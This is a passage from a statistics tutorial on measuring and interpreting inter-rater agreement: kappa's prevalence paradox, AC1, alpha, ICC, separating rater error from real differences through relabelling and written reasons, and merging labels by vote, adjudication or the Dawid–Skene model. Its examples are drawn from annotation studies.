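Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on nearly everything. If B had marked no messages, A and B would agree only on the messages A left unmarked. Chance agreement would equal raw agreement, so kappa would be 0 however high the raw agreement was. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two raters checked the output of a system for tracking AI harms through social media comments. Most of the output was correct, and kappa was 0.000 in the subsets where one rater gave every item the same label.

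### Why rare labels lower kappa

Now suppose two other colleagues, C and D, also agree on 80 of 100 messages, but each marks half of the messages as important.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the message | 10 | 40 |
| Only one marks it | 20 | 20 |
| Neither marks it | 70 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overlap | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

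Each pair disagreed on 20 messages. Random marking would have produced 50 disagreements between C and D but only 32 between A and B, because two people who mark few messages have few chances to differ. Disagreeing on 20 messages is therefore a worse result for A and B than for C and D.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) quantifies this effect with a model in which every item has a true label and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item. If two raters are each right 90 percent of the time, independently, they agree on 82 percent of messages, regardless of how many are important. Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 if half the messages are important, 0.39 if one in ten is, and 0.07 if one in a hundred is. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox.

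Counting the marks makes this look less paradoxical. If 10 of 1,000 messages are important, each of these raters would find nine of them and wrongly mark 99 of the other 990, so 11 of every 12 marks would be wrong. The raters are as accurate as before, but their marks are now poor evidence that a message is important. Vanbelle and colleagues describe reliability as the ability to distinguish between patients within a particular population, and by that standard kappa should fall. Kappa depends on both the raters and the messages, so a company can't use it to compare raters who worked on a busy inbox with raters who worked on a quiet one.

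Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the paradox in *TS-Skill* when experts reviewed AI-written questions about data that change over time. Six to ten reviewers accepted or rejected each question. When stronger models wrote the questions, raw agreement rose slightly, from 0.899 to 0.915 and then 0.917. As the questions improved, reviewers rejected fewer of them, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for chance agreement, fell from 0.246 to 0.107 and then to −0.011.

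Wang and colleagues warn against reading that last figure as low agreement. They point instead to 33 of the strongest model's 34 questions, each of which at least 80 percent of reviewers accepted. That is good evidence that the questions were acceptable, but their counts also show that when one reviewer rejected a question by this model, another reviewer of the same question rejected it only about 6 percent of the time. Rejections made up about 4 percent of all ratings, so the reviewers hardly agreed on which questions were bad. This did little harm in a check on overall quality, but an alpha near zero would be a serious warning in a project meant to find rare items, such as important messages.

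### Gwet's AC1

Gwet argues that the fault lies in how kappa estimates chance agreement. In his view raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess on only some of the items. Since nobody can observe the guesses, he estimates them from how evenly the labels split. A guesser would choose each of two labels about half the time, so a lopsided split suggests little guessing. If *p* is the average share of items that the raters mark, Gwet puts the probability of a guess at 4*p*(1 − *p*). Half of those guesses produce agreement, so

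chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

and his coefficient, AC1, then uses the same formula as kappa. For A and B, chance agreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 0.71. For C and D it is 0.60, the same as their kappa. AC1 therefore ranks A and B above C and D, while kappa ranks them below.

Gwet illustrates the need for a new coefficient, AC1, with two raters who sorted 125 people into "plus" and "minus". They agreed on 118 people, or 94 percent, yet Scott's pi was −0.03. AC1 for the same table is 0.94. But all 118 agreements were on "plus", and the raters disagreed about all seven people whom either called "minus". If the purpose was to find such people, 0.94 greatly overstates how well the raters agreed.

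AC1 can also be high for raters who pay no attention to the items. If A and B each marked five of 100 messages as important without reading them, they would agree on about 90 percent. Their kappa would be about 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.9. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random. Gwet assumes that raters who guess choose both labels equally often, which rules out this case, but a bored rater who has noticed that most messages are unimportant is unlikely to do that. The model also treats every label that isn't a guess as correct, so it can't account for raters who read a message properly and disagree about whether it matters.

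The choice between the two coefficients can change how far raters appear to agree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered "yes" to a criterion called "Complete" in only 11.8 percent of cases. Kappa for these answers was 0.411, while AC1 was 0.846. For a rare label such as "important", publishing the full table of counts is better because readers can then calculate the overlap and any coefficient they prefer.

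### Grades, groups and gaps

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, which loses information when the labels are grades. Suppose two colleagues grade 100 messages as 0 (never needs reading), 1 (this week) or 2 (today). Each gives 55 zeros, 30 ones and 15 twos, and they disagree about 20 messages. Their kappa is 0.66, whether those disagreements are between neighbouring grades or between "never" and "today".

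Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, multiplies each disagreement by a weight that grows with the distance between the grades:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement) / (weighted chance disagreement)

Quadratic weights, the usual choice, square the distance between ratings, so one step counts as 1 and two steps count as 4. With these weights, kappa is 0.81 if all 20 disagreements are one step apart, but 0.26 if they are all two steps apart, between "never" and "today". Linear weights, which count two steps as 2, give 0.73 and 0.47. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which weights they used.

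Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item it takes the share of all pairs of raters who agree. If three of five raters mark a message and two do not, four of the ten possible pairs agree, so the agreement on that message is 0.4. In general, if *n* raters label an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*,

agreement on the item = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where Σ means the sum over all the labels. Observed agreement is the average of this over the items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. The raters can be different people for different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

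Real projects often have gaps, because raters skip items or leave halfway through. Krippendorff's alpha allows for them, and it works with any number of raters and with several kinds of scale. As Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, it compares observed with expected disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the weighted average distance between pairs of labels given to the same item. Each pair from an item with *m* labels gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so that items with many labels do not dominate. Items with a single label drop out because they have no pairs. The expected disagreement is the average distance between labels paired at random across all the items.

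The distance between two labels depends on the scale. For categories with no order, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, and for ranks, it depends on how many of the labels fall between the two. In Krippendorff's example, four raters label 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers.

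For A and B, alpha is 0.378, slightly above their kappa of 0.375. The formulas in Vanbelle and colleagues show that when two raters apply unordered labels with no gaps, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. It can therefore differ noticeably from Cohen's kappa if one rater marks far more than the other. James (2026) states in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha and kappa are equivalent in this case, which isn't quite right.

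Alpha drops on graded scales when most scores are close together, much as it does when a label is rare. If all the items are about equally good, small differences between raters are as large as the differences between items. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), people scored AI-written justifications from 0 to 10. For coherence, alpha was −0.04 even though 92 percent of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

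The intraclass correlation describes this directly. It suits numerical scores, and in its simplest form it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items:

ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

James lists six versions, which differ by whether the same people rated every item, whether those people represent a larger pool, and whether the researchers will use single scores or averages. If one rater always scores ten points higher than another, the gap lowers a version that measures absolute agreement but doesn't affect one that measures consistency. It also doesn't affect an ordinary Pearson correlation, which Gailit and colleagues reported for their Estonian texts.

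| Measure | Raters | Labels | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Categories | Leaves out incomplete pairs |
| Overlap | Two | Yes or no | Needs no count of unmarked items |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Unordered categories | Leaves out incomplete pairs |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ordered grades | Leaves out incomplete pairs |
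| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number per item | Unordered categories | Does not allow them |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Categories, ranks or numbers | Allows them |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores | Simplest formulas need complete data |

### What counts as high agreement

Most researchers interpret a coefficient by looking it up on a scale, most commonly one from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called kappa values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

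Krippendorff is stricter in his textbook on content analysis, where he asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls kappas above 0.6 acceptable and those above 0.8 strong.

The same alpha can therefore be described in different ways. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) had 17 people grade how well AI assistants responded to needs that users had implied but not stated. Alpha was 0.69, which they describe as substantial reliability, but under Krippendorff's rule it would support only tentative conclusions. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.76, so the true value may be below even his lower limit.

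Small samples make the bands even less useful. With 100 messages, the 95 percent interval for A and B's kappa of 0.375 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.60, or from slight to moderate agreement. James recommends reporting these intervals with every coefficient.

Rare labels cause a deeper problem, because no fixed band can allow for them. Landis and Koch's scale rates A and B as "fair" and C and D as "moderate", although both pairs agreed on 80 messages. Switching A and B to AC1 would raise their rating to "substantial", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale should not be applied to AC1 at all. The right threshold must also depend on how much harm a wrong label would do. Labels that are good enough for sorting newsletters may be far too unreliable for deciding which patient a doctor sees first. James describes a proposal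 to replace universal cut-offs for subjective tasks with benchmarks from repeating the labelling. This would at least compare a project with others that had the same kind of items and the same question.

### Four auditors and 812 judgements

*NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of legal documents built to test search engines on the rules and regulations issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. It shows how researchers report agreement in practice, and what an agreement coefficient can leave out. The researchers took 46 queries based on frequent searches and selected about 20 documents for each. Four of the court's auditors, who had helped to curate the documents, independently graded them as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). Each auditor declined to judge some documents, which left 3,048 judgements on 812 pairs of a query and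 a document.

Fernandes and colleagues calculated quadratically weighted kappa for each pair of auditors. The values ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, which they describe as moderate to substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and consider acceptable for a search collection. Alpha would have covered all four auditors in one number and accounted for missing labels, but the separate kappas show that one auditor agreed less with the others.

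They also published how the grades fell, which is more informative than the kappas.

| Grades that one document received for a query | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All irrelevant | 360 |
| All partially relevant | 11 |
| All relevant | 66 |
| One step apart | 225 |
| Both irrelevant and relevant | 150 |

The auditors all gave the same grade to 437 pairs, or 54 percent, but most of these were documents they all judged irrelevant. At least one auditor saw some relevance in 452 pairs, and only 77 of those received unanimous grades. Those 77 include seven documents that one auditor had added and nobody else judged. In 150 pairs, 18 percent of the total, one auditor called a document relevant and another called it irrelevant.

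The auditors were especially inconsistent in their use of the middle grade. One gave it to 8 percent of documents and another to 23 percent. Quadratic weights penalize such differences lightly, which is reasonable if the grades will only be used to rank results roughly. But these labels are little help in identifying partially relevant documents, even if kappa is high.

Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. The first query, for example, was "regimento interno", or rules of procedure. The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts amended both. One auditor might count every related act as relevant, another might accept only the court's rules themselves, and a third might reject anything about the institute. Fernandes and colleagues had told the auditors to rely on their own reading of each query. They conclude that part of the variation comes from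 legitimate differences in interpretation, though kappa doesn't measure how large that part is.

### Averaging several raters

The coefficients so far mostly describe single ratings. If a project averages several ratings of each item, the average is more reliable, because the raters' individual departures from it partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

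*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Of the variation in single ratings, a share *r* comes from differences between items and 1 − *r* from everything else. Averaging *k* independent ratings does not change the first share but divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is the first share divided by the new total, *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and the average of ten has 3/3.7 = 0.81.

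Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used the formula in *PainterBench* to plan how many people should rate the creativity of each AI-made drawing. Individual raters agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.25, but the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80. The 0-to-4 grades in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* showed the same pattern, with an alpha of 0.571 for one person's grade and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for the panel's average. Because 0.571 fails Krippendorff's test while 0.802 is above the usual threshold for a good intraclass correlation, readers need to know whether a coefficient describes one rater or the panel.

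The gain in reliability applies only to the average. The calculation treats everything that makes two people rate the same item differently as error, including personal differences such as how they travel to work. Suppose half the staff of a large office drive to work and half cycle, and groups of ten rate a notice about the car park from 0 to 10. If drivers give it 10 and cyclists give it 0, a group's average will usually be near 5, and the averages of larger groups will tend to be even closer to 5, although nobody in the office would give the notice that score.

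Even a reliable average may predict one person's ratings poorly. If single-rating reliability is 0.3, one rater's ratings correlate at 0.30 with another's and at 0.49 with the average of ten other raters. With an unlimited number of raters, the average would be perfectly reliable, but the correlation would rise only to 0.55, the square root of 0.3.

The Brazilian grades have the same limitation. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like an intraclass correlation, so a typical kappa of 0.6 between two auditors implies a reliability of about 0.86 for the average of all four. The average grade could still be 1 ("partially relevant") for a document that two auditors called relevant and two called irrelevant.

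The effect of averaging ratings depends on why single ratings agree so poorly. If raters are careless, the average may describe what one of them cares about better than that person's own hurried label does. If they disagree because they have different jobs and interests, averaging replaces a person's correct label with a wrong one.

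## Telling mistakes from real differences between people

No agreement coefficient can show whether A and B disagree because one of them made a mistake or because different things matter to them. If only A marked the car-park notice, B may cycle to work, or B may drive and have skimmed past the date. A single label from each of fifty more colleagues would show how the office is split on the notice, but not which of those labels were mistakes.

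Ratings can reveal a person's habits even when each person rates each item only once. If B marks half as many messages as everyone else for a month, B probably has a stricter standard. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model for finding groups of raters who consistently label differently from other groups, and for separating them from raters who submit spam. In effect, ratings from several members of a group replace repeat ratings by one person. This is less useful for personal importance, because the only payroll clerk in the data may belong to no group. To find out whether her unusual labels are sincere, researchers need to ask her to label the items again, explain her labels, or review them.

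### A labels the messages again

Suppose A labels the same 100 messages again some weeks later, without seeing the first set of marks.

| | Second time: important | Second time: not |
|---|---|---|
| **First time: important** | 17 | 3 |
| **First time: not** | 3 | 77 |

A changed six labels when labeling the messages again, where 32 would have changed by chance, so the kappa between A's two sets of labels is 1 − 0.06/0.32 = 0.81. The kappa between A and B was 0.375. If they cared about the same messages and B were as consistent as A, they would have disagreed on about six messages, but they disagreed on 20. Most of their disagreement therefore looks like a stable difference in what they care about.

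A standard correction estimates what the kappa between two raters would be without slips. It divides their kappa by the square root of the product of each rater's kappa with their own second round. B has not relabelled anything yet, but if B's self-kappa is 0.81, like A's, the result is 0.375/0.81 = 0.46, so A and B would still differ a good deal if neither ever slipped. For slips to explain the whole disagreement, B's self-kappa would have to be about 0.17, which means that B would mark only about 7 of the original 20 messages again. That would be very careless, but only a second round from B can rule it out. The correction also assumes that slips are independent. A's self-kappa is uncertain too, because with 100 messages its 95 percent interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.96.

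*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring this kind of self-agreement alongside agreement between raters. But kappa can be too high if A remembers the first round and repeats old labels, including the mistakes. It can be too low as a measure of care if A's circumstances have changed, as with the landlord's letter, because some of the changed labels will be correct. A longer gap between rounds reduces the first problem and worsens the second. A can help by explaining each of the six changed labels, which would take a few minutes.

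The 94 unchanged labels may also contain mistakes. A might twice dismiss a supplier's final demand for payment as advertising because it came from an unfamiliar address.

### What goes into a label

Chew and colleagues describe these possibilities with a measurement-error model of the kind that psychologists and survey researchers use. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week might report two hours when first asked and four when asked again. The answers vary around a true value that has not changed. In labelling, the simplest version of the model attaches the true value to the item:

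*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₜ stands for the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*. Since most labels are categories, Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a hidden tendency to choose the correct label, which a curve then converts into a probability. To allow each rater a true label of their own, they replace μⱼ with

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
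| μⱼ | The true label that all raters share | A message reports that the office is closed today |
| βⱼ | The difficulty of the item | "Can we move it to Thursday?" puzzles every reader |
| ρᵢ | A rater's stable tendency across items | One colleague marks anything a manager sends |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Passing noise | A tired reader misses the line about a signature |
| δᵢⱼ | A rater's own departure from the shared label | The driver needs the car-park notice and the cyclist doesn't |

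The term ρᵢ resembles the error rates in Dawid and Skene's older model for merging labels. A rater can be erratic or consistently strict under either idea of truth.

One rating per person is not enough to separate δᵢⱼ from the noise σᵢⱼₜ, because both depend on the rater and the item, and a single label reveals only their combined effect. When the same person rates the item again, the noise changes but δᵢⱼ stays the same, provided that the rater's circumstances haven't changed. A change between rounds is therefore a sign of noise. Noise affects easy items too. Four months later, Gailit and colleagues' raters changed their scores even for texts on which they had first agreed, though mostly by no more than 25 points out of 100.

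Repeat ratings can show which labels are stable, but not whether a stable label is right. They can't separate μⱼ from βⱼ, because neither depends on the rater or the occasion. And if A mistakenly dismisses the supplier's demand in both rounds, the mistake looks the same as a personal preference.

### Reasons and second thoughts

Written reasons can reveal mistakes that a rater makes consistently. If A writes "advertising" beside the supplier's demand, a colleague can see that A misread it. If B writes "I cycle" beside the car-park notice, the label reflects B's circumstances and needs no correction.

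In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters read 500 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, and decided whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, producing 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same raters reviewed all of these without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

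In one pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled this a contradiction because the price in the text was in cents, not dollars. On review, the rater rejected that reason, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three raters accepted the reason, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a label that the first rater had given up.

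When raters reviewed their labels, they stood by 89 percent of them. Removing the labels they withdrew raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 different labels per item. So part of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained after the review. These proportions would not hold for ordinary text, because the researchers drew their items from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed.

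Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items contained an error that a rater identified in their own work. That count seems broader than their definition, under which only 129 of 878 distinct labels were errors. It probably includes items where one rater withdrew a reason while another stood by the same label.

A withdrawn label isn't always a mistake. The raters read one another's reasons during the review, so some may have been persuaded by a better argument. Others may have defended a careless label because it was theirs. Labeling again from scratch avoids this influence, but it doesn't show raters the considerations they missed the first time. A project that can do both should collect the new label first and show the old reasons afterwards.

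Other people have trouble guessing which labels a rater will withdraw. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the 100 labels whose reasons had received the fewest approvals from other raters. The raters who gave these labels had withdrawn 47 of them, compared with about 15 expected in a random selection. When the labels were ranked instead by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them, the figure was 35. Unpopular labels are therefore more likely than most to be errors, but a team that deleted them would mostly delete labels that their raters still believed.

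A rater's confidence is not a reliable way to tell a mistake from a real difference. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels if they were unsure, but 83 percent of responses contained only one. Most of the variation was therefore between people with clear views. But a person can have a clear view because they misread the item, or can have a different view a month later.

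### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues tested their model on the VariErr data and also used it to ask whether the task has one true label per item or one for each rater.

They first assumed that each item had one correct label, the one whose reasons won the most approval, and counted every other label as an error. The odds of error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, defined as those with more than one accepted label. This follows partly from the definition, because all but one of an ambiguous item's accepted labels count as errors.

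Chew and colleagues next counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it had rejected it. Differences between items almost disappeared, and differences between raters became large. They estimate that a typical rater withdrew about 7 percent of labels, a rater one standard deviation higher about 21 percent, and a rater one standard deviation lower about 2 percent. They take this as a sign that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between raters. But withdrawal rates depend on how many mistakes raters make or admit, which can differ between people even when every item has one true label.

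Their diagnostic for choosing between the two kinds of truth uses all the reviews, including reviews of other people's labels. It estimates how much the chance that a reviewer accepts a reason varies with the item, the reviewer, the label's author and the pairing of reviewer and author. If the variation comes mostly from the items, some items are hard for everyone and a shared truth is plausible. If it comes mostly from authors and pairings, certain people consistently understand each other but not the rest, which suggests individual truths.

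| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of reviewer and author | 0.23 |
| Author of the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to individual truth, but their figures fit a mixture at best. Their criterion for individual truth requires the author and pairing variances to be much larger than the item variance, and both are much smaller. The reviewer variance is the largest, but a generous reviewer who finds most reasons sensible may have the same truth as a strict one. In four of the 16 pairings, raters reviewed their own work, so some of the pairing variance may come from leniency towards themselves.

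Four raters are also too few to estimate how much raters in general vary. The analysis did not measure passing noise, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same original label. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can make the terms hard to separate, and that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. They offer the diagnostic as evidence, not proof. It would be more informative with dozens of raters who had each labelled some items twice.

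### Three psychiatrists

Interviews are another way to collect reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI-written answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together, then gave each answer eight scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm. Even so, the pooled reliability of a single rater, an intraclass correlation, was 0.269, meaning that only about 27 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to 0.525, which is only fair by the usual standards.

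The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer sets out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A colleague gave the same answers 3s, 4s and 5s, and the first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They were applying different standards, so more practice would remove the gap only if one of them gave up their standard.

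The case for principled disagreement on this quality is convincing because the stricter psychiatrist named a rule that others can apply. Anyone could test it by checking whether the 28 answers that did not get a 2 contain such a reminder.

The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the remaining 73 percent of the variation mixes stable standards with passing noise, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess self-consistency. The interviews also came after the scoring, and people can coherently explain decisions that were partly haphazard. Scores differed more for answers about suicide than for answers about attention disorders. The researchers attribute this to different tolerances for risk, but difficult cases may also make each psychiatrist less consistent.

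The article is also unclear about the two harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, yet treats the strict psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that this person saw more danger in the answers. If 5 is also the best score for harm, those scores mean the psychiatrist saw less danger, and so was not demanding on every scale.

### Assessors who contradict themselves

*Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) measured assessors' self-contradiction without asking anyone to relabel documents. TREC's collections of judged documents contain many near-identical documents, such as mirrored web pages and reissued news stories, and assessors often judged both copies for the same query. The researchers counted the pairs in which at least one copy was judged relevant and checked whether the other copy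 had the same label.

Assessors contradicted themselves on 15 to 19 percent of these pairs when the scale had two grades, and on 19 to 24 percent in the two web collections when it had three. Most contradictions on the three-grade scale were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". A changed the label on 6 (26 percent) of the 23 messages that A marked at least once. So a rater with a self-kappa of 0.81 can still contradict themselves, on the items that matter, about as often as the assessors whose inconsistency troubled Scholer and colleagues.

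Assessors tended to contradict themselves more when the two copies of a document were further apart. In one collection, an average of 133 other documents separated copies that got different labels, compared with 32 for copies that got the same label. The difference was in the same direction in all five collections and statistically significant in three. Assessors were more consistent if they had seen similar documents in between, which may have reminded them of their earlier decision. They also tended to repeat the label they had just given. Other assessors searched for relevant documents themselves, which tends to bring up similar documents together. They contradicted themselves on 8 percent of pairs, compared with 16 percent under the usual method for the same queries.

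Some of these changes may have been justified, since a reissued news story can contain an update, and an assessor might mark down a second copy because it adds nothing new. But assessors should be most likely to mark down a repeat when they see it soon after the first copy, and they judged copies seen close together most consistently. Forgetting and shifting standards explain the pattern better. Differences in taste between assessors can't explain the changes, because each assessor was compared only with himself or herself.

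### Principle or carelessness

Plank's account of human label variation assumes that people "usually provide their best judgements". The search assessors show that this assumption needs testing even with experienced raters. Calling a task subjective doesn't test the assumption. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then taking its subjectivity as a reason to treat the disagreement as real.

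In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of disagreement directly. Three crowd workers had labelled how the two parts of 100 short passages connect, for example as cause or contrast. The researchers examined all 300 labels and judged why each one differed from the others.

| Judgement | Share of labels |
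|---|---|
| Agrees with at least one other worker | 35% |
| The passage is ambiguous | 31% |
| The passage is hard to process, or a worker missed a subtle cue | 15% |
| Error: the researchers could not justify the label | 11% |
| The design of the task got in the way | 8% |

By this count, errors make up about a sixth of the labels that disagreed. The true share could well be higher, because a worker who guesses will sometimes pick a label that a researcher can defend. It could also be lower, because workers may have had reasons that the researchers didn't think of and didn't ask about. Yung and colleagues also found that some workers chose "no relation" when a passage was too difficult. Such labels are neither considered views nor simple carelessness, and Yung and colleagues conclude that ambiguity makes the two hard to tell apart.

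People who change their own labels aren't always being careless. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times over periods of up to ten months. The kappas between rounds were 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often gave the same function in a later round but started it one step earlier or later in the story. The expert seems to have been reconsidering where one phase of the plot ends and the next begins. However, this evidence comes from one reader, and Shvets devised the test for the pattern after noticing it.

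Neither claim holds for labels in general. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries show a stable difference in standards, and the search assessors' contradictions show that individual judgement drifts. For personal importance, stable differences should be large, because colleagues have different jobs. That is a reason to expect a rater's kappa with their own earlier labels to exceed their kappa with another rater, but a project still has to measure both. It can do this with little extra work by having every rater relabel a random tenth of the items and explain the labels that changed. If raters agree with themselves barely more than with each other, there is little evidence of personal differences, and merging the labels loses little information.

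## Combining several ratings into one label

Merging several raters' labels into one (aggregation) does little harm when the raters disagree mainly because of careless mistakes, but it can do considerable harm when they care about different things. Most projects merge labels in both cases, because standard training and testing methods require one gold label per item. Projects can take a vote, average the ratings, ask a senior rater to decide, drop the contested items or fit a statistical model.

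### Votes, averages and rulings

Majority vote gives each item the label that most raters chose. It works well if raters err independently and are right more often than wrong. If each rater is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no items, a majority of three is right on about 90 percent and a majority of five on about 94 percent. But adding raters makes the label worse when each is wrong more often than right, as on items that mislead most people. If each rater is right on 40 percent of items, a majority of five is right on about 32 percent.

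A vote also counts all raters equally, but studies have repeatedly found that raters differ in skill, as Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) describe paid raters who always pick the same option, often the first on the list, to finish quickly. If a few of these raters label the same item, they can outvote the careful ones.

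Averaging works well for grades, but it can produce a score that nobody gave, as with the car-park notice that drivers scored 10 and cyclists 0. A strict rater also lowers the average of every item she grades, so the items she skipped look better than they should. Subtracting each rater's average from her grades corrects for this if the raters saw similar mixes of items.

In adjudication, a senior rater settles the items on which the others disagree. This saves the senior rater's time but leaves shared mistakes in place. Two raters who are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no items, independently, will agree on 68 of 100 items and both be wrong on four of those. Even a senior rater who never errs would see only the other 32, so the finished labels would be 96 percent correct. Senior raters do err, and a project that treats their rulings as the truth cannot measure how often. Passonneau and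 Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, remark that people who want a single trustworthy rater still have to explain how they would assess that trust.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the true labels and each rater's accuracy together. The true labels would let us work out how accurate each rater is, and knowing that accuracy would let us make a good guess at the labels. They had patient records in mind, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

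The model gives each rater an error table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might choose. Write *e*ᵢ(*l* | *c*) for the probability that rater *i* gives label *l* to an item whose true label is *c*, and *p*(*c*) for the share of items whose true label is *c*. If *l*ᵢⱼ is the label that rater *i* gave item *j*, the likelihood of all the observed labels is

*L* = ∏ⱼ Σ_c *p*(*c*) ∏ᵢ *e*ᵢ(*l*ᵢⱼ | *c*)

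The product over raters assumes that their answers are independent given the true label. The formula sums over *c* because the true label is unknown. The algorithm repeats two steps to search for the error tables and shares that maximize *L*.

The E-step (expectation) takes the current error tables as given and calculates the probability that the true label of item *j* is *c*:

*T*ⱼ(*c*) = *p*(*c*) ∏ᵢ *e*ᵢ(*l*ᵢⱼ | *c*) / Σ_d *p*(*d*) ∏ᵢ *e*ᵢ(*l*ᵢⱼ | *d*)

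The M-step (maximisation) takes those probabilities as given and recalculates the error tables and shares:

*e*ᵢ(*l* | *c*) = (sum of *T*ⱼ(*c*) over the items that rater *i* labelled *l*) / (sum of *T*ⱼ(*c*) over all items that rater *i* labelled)

*p*(*c*) = (sum of *T*ⱼ(*c*) over all items) / (number of items)

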